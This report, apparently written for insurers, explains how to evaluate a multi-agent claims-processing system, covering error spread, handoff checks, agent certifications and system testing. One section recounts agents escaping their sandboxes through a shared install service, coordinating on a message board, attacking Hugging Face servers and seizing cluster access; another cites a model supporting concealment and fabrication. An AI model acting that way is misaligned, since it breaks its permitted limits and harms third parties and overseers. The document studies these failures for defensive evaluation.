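If a single agent fails on 53% of tasks, a group of agents can't fail 17 times as often, because a failure rate can't exceed 100%. A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) also limits the increase when failure rates are lower. If *n* agents work on separate parts, each part fails independently with probability *p*, and one bad part spoils the result, the failure rate is at most *n* times *p*. For example, four agents that each fail 5% of the time produce a bad result 18.5% of the time, 3.7 times as often as one agent. Kim and colleagues' main comparison used at most four agents, so under these assumptions a factor of 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates.

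Independent agents also never read one another's work. Their errors can reach the final output but can't spread from one agent to another, even though this design has the highest "amplification". When Kim and colleagues controlled for other measures of coordination, the trace-level factor on its own did not significantly predict success. An evaluator shouldn't use 17.2 or 4.4 to forecast wrong payments.

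### Whether a central orchestrator helps

Kim and colleagues' results are more useful when separated by task. The table shows each design's success relative to a single agent with the same total computing budget.

| Task | Success of a single agent | Independent agents | Central orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
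| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read company filings while another reads the news, and the orchestrator can compare what they find. In the crafting game, each step depends on the previous one. A single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the object. In the multi-agent system, the orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and the messages used up much of the budget. An insurer that can spend more on each claim might lose less than these figures suggest.

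Central coordination reduced some kinds of error. Centrally coordinated agents omitted earlier information at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Central coordination didn't always beat debate between equals, which gained 9.2% on web research and 5.6% on office tasks. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks per configuration. The most robust finding was that adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on about 45% of tasks. Newer models will pass that level on more kinds of work.

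These results seem to conflict with those of Xie and colleagues, who found the hub to be the most dangerous place for an error. But a hub that checks its workers can contain their mistakes and still spread its own. In LangGraph, if an error were equally likely to start at the hub or at any of four workers, its average spread would be

(100% + 4 × 9.7%) ÷ 5 ≈ 28%

An error reaches far fewer agents in a network with a hub than in one where everyone is connected, where it reaches nearly all of them. The advantage shrinks if the hub makes more errors than its workers, and an orchestrator that summarises every message has many opportunities to make them. An insurer should therefore spend more on checking what its orchestrator writes than on checking any one sub-agent, and should ask whether the work divides well enough to need an orchestrator.

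### Checks at handoffs

A check at a handoff reduces acceptance, which corresponds to raising *d* in the recurrence. Xie and colleagues built one that splits each message into short statements and compares them with a record of confirmed statements. Statements that follow from the record go through. Those that contradict it go back to the sender for a rewrite, along with the conflicting evidence. The operator chooses how to handle the rest, which are uncertain. "Speed" mode lets them through with a label, "Balanced" verifies those from central agents, and "Strict" verifies all of them.

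The table compares these modes with self-reflection, in which each agent reviews its own message, and with AGrail, an existing guardrail that checks whole messages. Every run contained a planted false claim.

| Method | Final result free of the false claim | Usable and free of it | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
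| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

AGrail kept the false claim out of most results, but usually by preventing the system from producing anything usable.

The new method performed well below its average in some cases. In LangGraph, the Speed mode kept the false claim out in only 58% of runs under one kind of disguised message, and all three modes did so in 77% under another. The verifier also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built. An insurer has no such reference for checking whether a particular plumber replaced a particular hose. Every run in the main comparison contained a false claim, so the results don't show how often the method blocks true statements in ordinary use.

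Flagging a false claim is a poor safeguard if no other agent has to act on the flag. When the researchers kept the screening but switched off blocking and rewriting, the false claim stayed out of the final result in only 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no defence. The screening-only system also used nearly five times as many tokens as the undefended one.

False alarms build up when a system has several checks. If each check wrongly stops 4% of correct claims, three checks in a row stop

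1 − 0.96³ ≈ 11.5%

of them at least once. The insurer can limit this by placing strict checks only where an error would reach many agents or where the next action is hard to reverse. A program that compares the amount in the claim file with the total on the quote would have caught the misread $4,800 cheaply, provided it read the total separately.

### Different models

Using different models for different agents reduces failures with a shared cause, such as a bad update, and can make a recipient more likely to notice the sender's mistake. The benefit is smaller when the models tend to make the same errors, which also makes voting among agents less reliable. Using several models also means more contracts, more versions to track and more work whenever one of the models changes.

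Mixing models can also make the system less accurate. In a small test of 13 mixed teams on web research, Kim and colleagues found that centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the strong model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2.0 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. In centralised teams, strong sub-agents with a weaker orchestrator did better than the reverse, which fits the earlier finding that a weak reader can mislead a strong orchestrator. An insurer that wants variety should choose a second model about as good as the first and use it where one agent checks another.

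### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the system's state, such as the claim file and each agent's notes after the document reader has finished. Rollback means returning to that copy and continuing from there. Both reduce the damage from an error rather than prevent it. Once somebody has found the misread quote, the insurer can discard everything that depended on it without restarting the whole claim.

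Frequent checkpoints take up storage and time, but widely spaced ones force the system to repeat more correct work. A checkpoint saved after the misreading preserves the error, so the system should check the main facts before it saves. It also needs to record which facts each result used, because otherwise a rollback may correct the claim file but leave the $4,800 in the customer's claims history. False records can also survive in agents' own summaries.

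Errors can go unnoticed for a long time in some kinds of work. Reid and colleagues contrast programming, where a test often exposes a mistake quickly, with long-range planning, where early errors compound over every later step. Processing insurance claims can resemble planning, since the insurer may discover a wrong payment only when the customer's next claim arrives. The insurer therefore needs to keep checkpoints for months.

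Rollback can't recover money that has left the bank or an extract that the fraud checker's seller has already received. The insurer should therefore run its most thorough check before each action that can't be undone. It also needs to limit retries, because an agent that repeats the same rejected figure would otherwise keep the system busy indefinitely. Xie and colleagues cap the number of rewrites and then leave out statements that still contradict the record.

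### Automatic stops

An automatic stop halts payments when warnings become too frequent, which limits how many customers an error affects. Unlike a check between two agents, it also works when several agents' errors have the same cause.

Suppose the final check normally flags 2% of claims. The insurer processes 1,000 claims a day in batches of 50 and stops payments if a batch contains five or more flagged claims. If the claims are independent, a normal batch has about a 0.3% chance of triggering the stop. At 20 batches a day, there would be about one false stop every sixteen days. If a faulty update raises the share of flagged claims to 20%, the first affected batch has about a 98% chance of triggering the stop.

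A lower threshold would catch smaller problems but delay honest customers more often. After a storm, many legitimate claims may look unusual at once, and the stop could hold up payments when customers most need them. The insurer has to decide in advance who may restart payments and what that person must check first.

The stop depends entirely on warnings. If every agent accepts the misread $4,800 and the final check compares the payment only with the claim file, no warning is raised and payments continue. The insurer can reduce this risk by having a person compare a small random sample of payments with the original documents each day, including payments on claims that raised no warning.

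## Checking the certificates that sub-agents carry

The insurer can inspect, correct and roll back the agents it built. The fraud checker runs on its seller's servers, so the insurer depends largely on a certificate for that agent. Suppose the certificate covers version 3.1 of the checker, which an assessor tested in March 2026 on motor claims, using photographs of the original invoices. The certificate expires in March 2027. By October 2026 the seller is running version 3.4, and the insurer is sending it text extracts from home claims.

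### Six checks on one certificate

This certificate can be authentic without being evidence for the "low risk" verdict on the ruined floor. The insurer has to make six checks, and a pass on one doesn't make up for a failure on another.

| Check | How the insurer can make it | Result for the fraud checker |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer is genuine | Find the issuer's public register without using the seller's link, and look up the certificate there | Pass |
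| The certificate is current | Compare the dates and look for a suspension or withdrawal | Pass, until March 2027 |
| The running agent is the certified one | Compare the certified version and settings with a signed attestation from the seller's servers | Fail: 3.1 certified, 3.4 running |
| The tested use matches this use | Compare the kinds of claim, countries, languages and amounts | Fail: motor claims tested, home claims in use |
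| The assumptions hold here | Compare the inputs and safeguards in the tests with the insurer's own | Fail: photographs tested, text extracts in use |
| The evidence is adequate | Read the full report, including the number of tests and the failures | Unknown until the seller supplies the report |

A program can check the issuer, dates and version before every call, but someone who knows the claims business has to judge the use, assumptions and evidence.

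Version numbers are weak evidence of which agent is running. The seller could rewrite the checker's instructions or switch to another model and still call the product 3.1. A hash is better evidence because it is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes whenever the file does. But if the seller's own servers compute the hash, the insurer still has to trust the seller. Removing that dependence would require an attestation from an outside party or tamper-resistant hardware.

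The difference in inputs may be the most damaging of the three failures. A checker that spots forged invoices by their mismatched typefaces can't do so if it receives only the extracted text. In assume-guarantee reasoning, nobody has discharged the assumption that the checker sees the invoice.

The report can also contain too little evidence. Suppose it shows that the checker caught all 60 forged invoices in the test. A checker that misses one forgery in twenty would still catch all 60 about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The insurer should also ask what the seller let the assessor see, because assessors often struggle to get access to the systems and documents they need, according to Partnership on AI.

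Some assessments are specific enough to make these checks easy. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* describes one for a product that controls agents' permissions. The product's maker says the security firm NCC Group evaluated 72 claims about version 26.2 and found none unmet and one area of doubt, accessibility. A buyer can check whether it runs the same version and decide whether the doubt matters.

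### Certifying a company or an agent

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. A certifier examines whether the seller has such a system and keeps improving it. The certifier doesn't measure how well each agent performs, so the seller could meet the standard and still sell a checker that misses many forged invoices.

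STAR for AI is a programme of the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation for cloud and AI security, based on a catalogue of controls called the AI Controls Matrix. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* lists two levels. At Level 1, the provider itself documents how its AI service implements the controls, and it can add an automated validation of its answers. At Level 2, the provider extends a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, or for the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001, to cover the catalogue. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) opened Level 2 in November, and Microsoft and Zendesk were the first to reach it.

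AIUC-1 comes closer to certifying an agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls, covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Each year an outside auditor collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC tests the agent every quarter. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor, describes a review of production code, configuration and logs, and testing with thousands of adversarial prompts.

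Adversarial prompts test whether someone can manipulate the agent into misbehaving. They do not reliably predict how many forged plumber's invoices the agent will miss on an ordinary day, which is what the insurer most needs to know. Zeltser adds that vendors can satisfy some of the safety and society controls with documents alone. He also advises buyers to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

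| Scheme | What the assessor examines | What stays open for the claims system |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the seller manages its AI | How well any of its agents performs |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | The seller's AI security controls, on top of an ISO certificate | Whether the verdicts are right |
| AIUC-1 | An agent the seller has chosen, and the controls around it | Whether the verdicts are right for the insurer's extracts, and what the orchestrator does with them |

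The last row includes the word "chosen" because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", as Zeltser points out, so the vendor decides what counts as one and which to certify. Firms with several agents typically start with the riskiest, according to an explanation of the process published by the Cloud Security Alliance. If the seller certified only the agent that answers its customers' emails, a buyer can't learn anything about the fraud checker from the AIUC-1 logo on the seller's website.

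AIUC's own *Response to Consultation*, addressed to the Financial Stability Board, recommends that financial firms assess the complete system, including sub-agents, memory, delegated authority and the points at which people approve actions. AIUC argues that assessing the underlying model alone can't establish whether a configured deployment is under proper control. By the same reasoning, a firm can't establish whether its claims system is under proper control by assessing only the fraud checker.

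### The Alliance's draft for agentic systems

A March 2026 draft scheme from the Cloud Security Alliance would go further toward a composite evaluation. The assessor would check each type of sub-agent, then test the system end to end while sub-agents returned faulty responses. In a system with more than 20 types, the assessor could check a sample instead.

The end-to-end tests would cover what the orchestrator does when the fraud checker returns "low risk" on an obvious forgery, which no certificate for the checker can cover. Sampling would weaken the result for large systems. If an assessor picked 10 of 40 sub-agent types at random, each type would have a 75% chance of not being examined, so a buyer would need the list of sampled types as well as the certificate. The claims system has only four types, and the assessor would examine them all.

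It is unconfirmed whether the Alliance has adopted the draft. The levels on its STAR for AI page apply to AI services in general. In April, the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) announced an annex on catastrophic risk. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) let companies on its public STAR Registry add a trustmark to their listings for AIUC-1, an existing certification for agents. If a seller claims to hold the Alliance's agentic certificate, the insurer should ask for the final text of the scheme.

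### A limit on autonomy

A proposed autonomy certificate would set the highest level of independence at which an agent may operate. Each of its five levels gives the user a different role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and a written case that the agent never acts above the claimed level. The body would then run its own tests. In one suggested procedure, the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and the tester adds more human involvement each round until the agent succeeds often enough.

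For a single agent, such a certificate would establish roughly when a person has to step in. It may not do so when the agent works with others, because an agent certified to need an approver may get its approval from the orchestrator. The suggested procedure even allows an AI agent to play the user in simulations. Four agents could each hold an approver-level certificate and approve one another's actions without any person looking at the claim. The insurer would have to trace every approval to a person before relying on the certified level.

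### A certificate for permitted behaviour

Tuan and Sanyal propose a "Trust Certificate" that combines test results with a formal description of what the agent may do. They call this description the operational envelope:

*E* = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

Π is the set of permitted actions, Σ the subject areas, Φ the conditions that must always hold, Γ the applicable regulations and Λ the level of autonomy. An agent that passes at least 95% of its tests is "approved". An agent that passes between 80% and 95% is "conditional", and a person has to review it before deployment. The system blocks agents that pass less than 80%.

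These thresholds are illustrative, and no agent in the pilot reached 95%. A valid certificate would also need test scenarios that cover at least 95% of the applicable regulatory requirements, but in the main pilot the proposed way of generating scenarios covered 48.3% on average and 39% for US insurance. The pilot's test suites had 30 scenarios each, so an agent that is wrong 10% of the time would pass at least 29, and be wrongly approved, in about 18% of attempts. Tuan also founded the company whose platform the study evaluates.

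For a team of certified agents, Tuan and Sanyal suggest taking the intersection of the envelopes, though they leave the details to future work. This works well for conditions of use. Suppose the document reader is certified for home and motor claims, the policy checker only for home claims, and the fraud checker only for motor claims. No kind of claim falls under all three certificates, so the insurer can't rely on them together for any claim.

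Intersecting the agents' permissions gives the wrong answer, as it did with Tripathi and colleagues' rule for tools, because specialist agents may have no permissions in common. Connected agents can also do more together than any of them can alone. An evaluator should therefore intersect the conditions of use but combine the permissions. This does not show whether the handoffs preserve what the agents found.

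Tuan and Sanyal also suggest verifying the protocol between agents, which covers message types, their order and the rules for escalation. This would suit the fraud checker, because the insurer can check the messages that cross the company boundary without seeing inside the agent.

### A proof for each action

In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes attaching a proof to an action rather than a certificate to an agent. The insurer writes a rule in formal logic, and a compiler translates it into an expression that equals zero when the rule holds and is positive otherwise. The agent must attach a short cryptographic proof that the expression equals zero. The receiving system rejects the action if the proof fails, so it doesn't need to trust the agent or repeat the agent's work.

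In Gabbay's translation, an equality becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose the insurer's rule is that a payment must equal the repair cost minus the excess, and that it must either be at most $5,000 or have a handler's approval. The expression is

(payment − (cost − excess))² + *L* × *H*

where *L* is 0 if the payment is within the limit and 1 if it isn't, and *H* is 0 if a handler has approved it and 1 if not. For the ruined floor,

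(4,300 − (4,800 − 500))² + 0 × 1 = 0

and the payment can go ahead. If the policy checker forgot the excess and the payment agent tried to send $4,800, the expression would be 500², or 250,000, and no valid proof would exist.

If every payment needed such a proof, the insurer could rule out a class of wrong payments, whichever agent was at fault. But the proof covers only the encoded rule and the figures supplied. If the document reader misreads an $1,800 quote as $4,800, the expression still equals zero. Gabbay stresses that a proof doesn't show that the policy was wise or the compiler free of bugs.

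The method suits the payment agent much better than the fraud checker, because nobody has a formula for deciding whether an invoice looks forged. A version of the proof that hides private data could let the seller show that its checker followed an agreed rule without revealing other customers' records. A practical implementation is still in progress, and the amount of computation needed to produce the proofs still needs to be measured.

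### Two precedents for certified parts

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has rules for products built from parts that evaluators have already assessed. One part, the dependent component, relies on services from another, the base component. The developer lists those services, and the evaluator checks whether the earlier evaluation of the base component covered them. She then tests the parts together and looks for weaknesses the combination creates. Under these rules, she can confirm resistance only to attackers of fairly limited ability, because she sees less of the base component's design than a full evaluation would require.

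In the claims system, the orchestrator depends on the fraud checker to use a text extract to detect forged invoices in home claims. The March assessment didn't cover that service, so an evaluator who followed the Common Criteria approach would find the gap from the documentation before running any tests.

In a SOC 2 report, an auditor gives an opinion on a service company's controls over security and related matters, under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Those rules allow two ways of dealing with a subcontractor. With the inclusive method, the company describes the subcontractor's relevant controls as part of its own system, and the auditor tests them too. With the carve-out method, the auditor leaves those controls out, and the company has to disclose what the subcontractor does and which controls it assumes the subcontractor has.

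| | Common Criteria, composed product | SOC 2, inclusive | SOC 2, carve-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the outside part | Its earlier evaluation, plus new evidence about how the parts connect | Tests of the subcontractor's relevant controls | None from the subcontractor's own controls |
| What the buyer still has to do | Confirm that it uses the evaluated configuration | Check the scope and dates | Obtain evidence that the assumed controls exist |

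The carve-out method is a particular risk with AI products. If the seller rents its model from another company and the auditor carves that company out, the report omits the part of the product that most affects its verdicts. The inclusive method would cover the model provider's controls, but only if the provider cooperated, and a large provider has little reason to cooperate for one small customer. Even an inclusive report covers only controls, so the insurer still needs a test of how many forgeries the checker catches.

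The Common Criteria approach is the better model for the insurer, because the evaluator has to compare what one part needs from another with what somebody has shown about that other part. But it was designed for products that change slowly, and a fraud checker may change every few weeks.

### Changes that outdate a certificate

Tuan and Sanyal would tie each certificate to the agent's code, its model version and the version of the formal rules behind the tests. A change to any of these would invalidate the certificate. The rule is clear but expensive, because a seller that adjusted its prompt twice a month would need 24 certificates a year.

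After a change, AIUC recommends a targeted reassessment if the assessor can show which parts are unaffected. Its list of triggers includes new models, prompts, data sources, tools, permissions, customer groups and threats, as well as incidents. Similarly, under the Common Criteria system, the developer analyses the impact of a change. The certificate can stay in force after a minor change, but a major one requires a new evaluation.

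| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The seller moves to a newer model | Accuracy on forged and genuine claims, and the adversarial tests |
| Prompt | The seller instructs the checker to flag fewer claims | Missed forgeries and false alarms |
| Tool | The checker can now search the web | Tests with malicious pages and with private data that might leak |
| Permission | The insurer lets "low risk" release payments of up to $10,000 | Tests of the limits and approvals, with the larger loss in mind |
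| Input | The orchestrator stops including invoice numbers in the extract | Accuracy on the new extract |

The insurer makes the last two changes itself. The seller may never hear of them, and its certificate will look as valid as before. The insurer therefore needs its own list of triggers, as well as a contract that requires the seller to report its updates.

Targeted reassessment is riskier for language models than for ordinary software, because one new line in a prompt can alter verdicts on claims that seem unrelated to it. A sensible safeguard is to rerun an entire fixed set of claims with known outcomes after every change, however small. The set will become outdated as forgers change their methods, even if the seller changes nothing.

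### Who pays the assessor

Sellers usually choose and pay the assessors who certify their products. An assessor who fails too many products may lose business to a more lenient one. Zeltser sees this risk in AIUC-1, where the vendor picks the auditor, and a larger one in AIUC's own position, because AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents. He compares this to credit-rating agencies taking payment from the companies they rated, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

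An entry in the STAR Registry doesn't add an independent opinion, because the Alliance relies on the AIUC-1 certification for the trustmark. The Alliance was also a technical contributor to AIUC-1, according to its own announcement.

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance business keeps them honest, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, the notes to an interview with co-founder Rajiv Dattani, describes the tester as having "skin in the game". Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that the company wanted to build insurance, audits and certification together.

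This reply's strength depends on how much of a loss AIUC would bear. If a partner insurer carried the policies and AIUC earned only a commission, a $1 million claim would fall mainly on the partner, while AIUC would lose future commission and some of its reputation. If AIUC had to pay even a tenth of the claim, it would lose $100,000 and have a much stronger reason to test strictly. Neither incentive helps if the seller holds a certificate but never buys the insurance.

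LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance in a related case, that of companies developing the most advanced models, so that insurers would stake their own capital on their risk assessments. That argument also depends on the insurer bearing the loss.

An assessor's conflict of interest doesn't make its test results wrong, but it makes the raw results more useful than the verdict, because a buyer can examine them for itself. The insurer should ask who selected the assessor, who would pay if the certified agent failed, and how many applicants the assessor has turned down. The insurer can also remove the conflict by using its own old claims to test the checker, though this takes some staff time.

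### Accept, retest, restrict or reject

AIUC leaves the final decision to the institution that uses the agent, which is right, because the assessor doesn't know how much fraud the insurer can tolerate.

| Decision | When it fits | For the fraud checker |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | All six checks pass | The seller supplies good results for version 3.4 on text extracts from home claims |
| Retest | The issuer is genuine, but the version, use or inputs differ | The firms run old home claims with known outcomes through version 3.4 |
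| Restrict | The insurer needs the agent before the retest is complete and can limit the harm | "Hold" still stops a payment, but "low risk" no longer releases a large one |
| Reject | The certificate is false, the seller refuses the evidence or the retest goes badly | The insurer disconnects the checker and sends its cases to people or another product |

Given the certificate it has, the insurer should retest the fraud checker and restrict it in the meantime. If 150 of the insurer's 1,000 daily claims are above $2,000 and a handler spends ten minutes reviewing each, the restriction requires 25 hours of work a day. Raising the threshold would reduce that work, but forgers who learned of the new threshold could keep their invoices just below it.

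If the retest goes well, the insurer should record the version it accepted, the kinds of claim and the extract format covered, any unresolved findings, the person responsible, and the changes that would reopen the decision. The acceptance covers only the fraud checker in that role, so the insurer still has to test the claims system with the checker connected.

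## Testing the assembled system

Suppose the retest goes well and the insurer accepts version 3.4 of the fraud checker for text extracts from home claims. An evaluator can now test all five agents together, but she first has to decide what counts as part of the system, because her tests will miss any fault that enters through something she left out.

### Drawing the boundary

| Part | In the claims system | Easy to overlook |
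|---|---|---|
| Agents | The orchestrator and four sub-agents | Extra copies of the document reader on busy mornings |
| Models | The model version behind each agent | Settings such as reasoning effort |
| Prompts | Each agent's standing instructions | Instructions the orchestrator writes during a run |
| Tools | Text recognition, contract lookup, bank access | The second text-recognition tool, used only for blurred pages |
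| Permissions | The $5,000 payment limit | Access left over from earlier tests |
| Shared records | The claim file | The customer's claims history and the log storage |
| Outside services | The fraud checker and the model providers | An update service that several agents use |
| Human approvals | The handler who approves larger payments | Whoever replaces her when she is away |

The evaluator can't name in advance the agents that an orchestrator creates during a run. She can record which agents may create others, how many they may create, and what permissions the new agents may have. She can also run some tests with the maximum number of agents active. The trace should identify each new agent and the agent that created it.

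The insurer's design documents are a good start for this list, but they describe only the connections that somebody intended.

### Isolated agents that became connected

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on hacking tasks. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer, and was supposed to have no contact with the other agents or the internet. But they could all install software through the same internal service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents turned that service into a message board.

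In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. METR concluded that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, so tests of single agents would have underestimated the danger.

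These counts are approximate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, their data missed a small part of the activity, and they had to leave much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents".

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages. In early July, the company rebuilt the service after heavy use by agents crashed it. The rebuild wiped the messages, but the people leading the response did not know how significant the message board was. Agents had a new board running on 8 July, the day OpenAI says it completed the rebuild. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counted several such missed warnings.

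The tests also ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products have. The production safeguards would have detected the incident, according to OpenAI's technical report. An insurer should therefore keep its monitoring on during tests and connect the test system only to a dummy bank account.

The evaluator of the claims system should list every service that two or more agents can reach, then check whether one agent can read what another has stored there. If it can, she either closes the connection or tests it like any other handoff. She needs to repeat the check after a repair, since deleting the stored messages does not close the connection.

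### Recording the configuration and testing the parts

Next, she records the version or value of everything inside the boundary, because even a minor setting can change how agents interact. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), gpt-5.4-mini agents coordinated through shared memory in 22 of 30 valid runs with reasoning effort set to "none", and in 7 of 28 with it set to "low". The prompts and random seeds were identical. Agents wrote to the shared memory much less often at the "low" setting. The researchers had to exclude about two-fifths of all runs, but the gap remained among the 17 simulated worlds that were valid at both settings, where agents coordinated in 12 at "none" and 5 at "low".

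The evaluator then tests each agent alone, using the kind of input it receives in the live system. Even then, an agent can look safer alone than it is in the system. *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol an objective that permitted concealment and fabrication. The model's advice on balance opposed the objective when the model saw it directly, but supported it when other agents had reworded the objective and passed on only its preferred direction.

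### Ordinary claims and a single-agent baseline

The next runs use ordinary past claims with known outcomes and no planted faults. The evaluator also gives these claims to a single agent with the same information, tools and budget, to find out whether the insurer needs five agents.

Comparing a team of agents with a single model is fair only if the single-model baseline is strong. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), the model working alone reviews its answer before the answer is graded, which replaces some of the checking a team provides. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025) compares an orchestrated team with each of four models, because a team that beats their average may still do worse than the best one.

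Suppose 300 claims give these results:

| | Single agent right | Single agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents right | 255 | 20 |
| Five agents wrong | 10 | 15 |

The five agents succeed on 91.7% of claims and the single agent on 88.3%. Only the 30 claims on which they differ help to show which is better, and the team succeeds on 20 of these. Under the exact McNemar test, which *Beyond the Strongest LLM* also uses, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time if the two were equally good. The evaluator needs more claims before she can conclude that the team is more accurate. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) had the same difficulty. It tested two ways of sharing information between agents against no sharing and found no detectable effect, but it had only 8 to 17 informative pairs of runs.

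There are reasons besides accuracy to use several agents. The insurer may want to keep bank access away from the agent that reads customers' documents, even if one agent could settle claims equally well.

The evaluator also replaces one component at a time. If she replaces the document reader's output with correct, hand-typed data, the resulting improvement is the most that a better document reader could achieve. If she replaces the fraud checker with a program that always returns "low risk" and the payments hardly change, either the checker rarely flags a payment or the orchestrator ignores its output.

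### Changing only the coordination

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* applied this kind of control to coordination between agents. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had five arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 predict the outcomes of 100 questions from Polymarket, a betting site. They kept the model, tools, prompt template and maximum reply length the same, and varied which agents exchanged messages, who decided and how the system combined the answers.

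The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| Arrangement | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of agents | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Independent agents, answers averaged | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
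| Debate | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until the agents agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |

None of the ten pairwise t-tests found a significant difference. A second method, which repeatedly resampled the questions, suggested that discussion until agreement was worse than three of the others, but the differences were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming that this arrangement is weaker would take roughly 400 to 500 questions. Detecting a difference between the orchestrator and the independent agents would take more than a million, because their scores were almost identical on the questions that every arrangement completed.

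The costs differed much more clearly. The orchestrator cost three times as much as the independent agents without scoring better. The researchers had also expected a central agent to improve calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, but it didn't. These results come from one model and one kind of task, with web search turned off. The study had no single-agent baseline, so it can't show that any of the five teams was worth building instead of a single agent.

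### The same output by different routes

*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) reports much larger differences that the task score did not show. Teams of agents reviewed code containing planted errors, and every team found at least one. But orchestrators hidden from their workers produced more private monologue and participated less in the public discussion. On Fukui's measure of "dissociation", these orchestrators scored 3.56 standard deviations above the workers in the same runs.

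Logan Kelly (2026), in a blog post for Waxell, which sells software for recording what agents do, describes the design in more detail. Fukui did 365 runs with five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents each, and each piece of code contained three errors. Teams had a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no leader, and Fukui tested each structure under two levels of pressure to behave in an aligned way. In a small pilot with Llama 3.3 70B, the share of reviews that found any error fell from 89% to 11% over three rounds, so the perfect score may be specific to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

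Fukui's study gives evaluators a reason to compare traces as well as results. If two versions of the claims system pay the same amounts, but one consults the fraud checker only after paying, the insurer should reject that version. The study doesn't establish Fukui's stronger conclusion, that the systems were unsafe even though their output was flawless. A team that found one error scored the same as a team that found all three, so a stricter task might have exposed differences in the output too. A high score for "dissociation" also doesn't show that a system would harm anyone.

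### Contracts and deliberate faults

A program can catch that wrong order if someone has written a rule against it. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, call such rules contracts. They propose recording every message, tool call, memory change and delegation in one trace, with links from each claim to its evidence. A program then checks the trace against the contracts and reports the first step that broke one.

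A contract can apply to a single step, such as "this agent may not call the bank", or to the whole run, such as "the system pays each claim at most once". Paduraru and colleagues also suggest a contract for progress. The program adds up unfinished sub-tasks, pending approvals and active retries, and reports a violation if a set number of steps pass without the total decreasing or the run ending. This would catch the policy checker and document reader querying the same date forever.

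For stress tests, they propose searching for the smallest disturbance that breaks a contract. Each disturbance has a cost:

cost = *a* × (tokens changed) + *b* × (faults triggered) + *c* × (size of the change to a response)

If the search finds that altering three words on an invoice can cause a double payment, the insurer has a more urgent problem than if causing one takes three simultaneous outages. However, which disturbance counts as smallest can depend on the choice of weights *a*, *b* and *c*.

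Fault injection tests how the system handles ordinary breakdowns. The tester makes a service time out or return damaged or outdated data, or makes two agents write to shared memory at once. Paduraru and colleagues count a fault as contained if the system detects it within a set number of steps, responds within a further set number, and still produces a result that satisfies the contracts. For example, if the contract database returns last year's policy, the policy checker has to detect the old date, fetch the current version and use it to calculate the payment.

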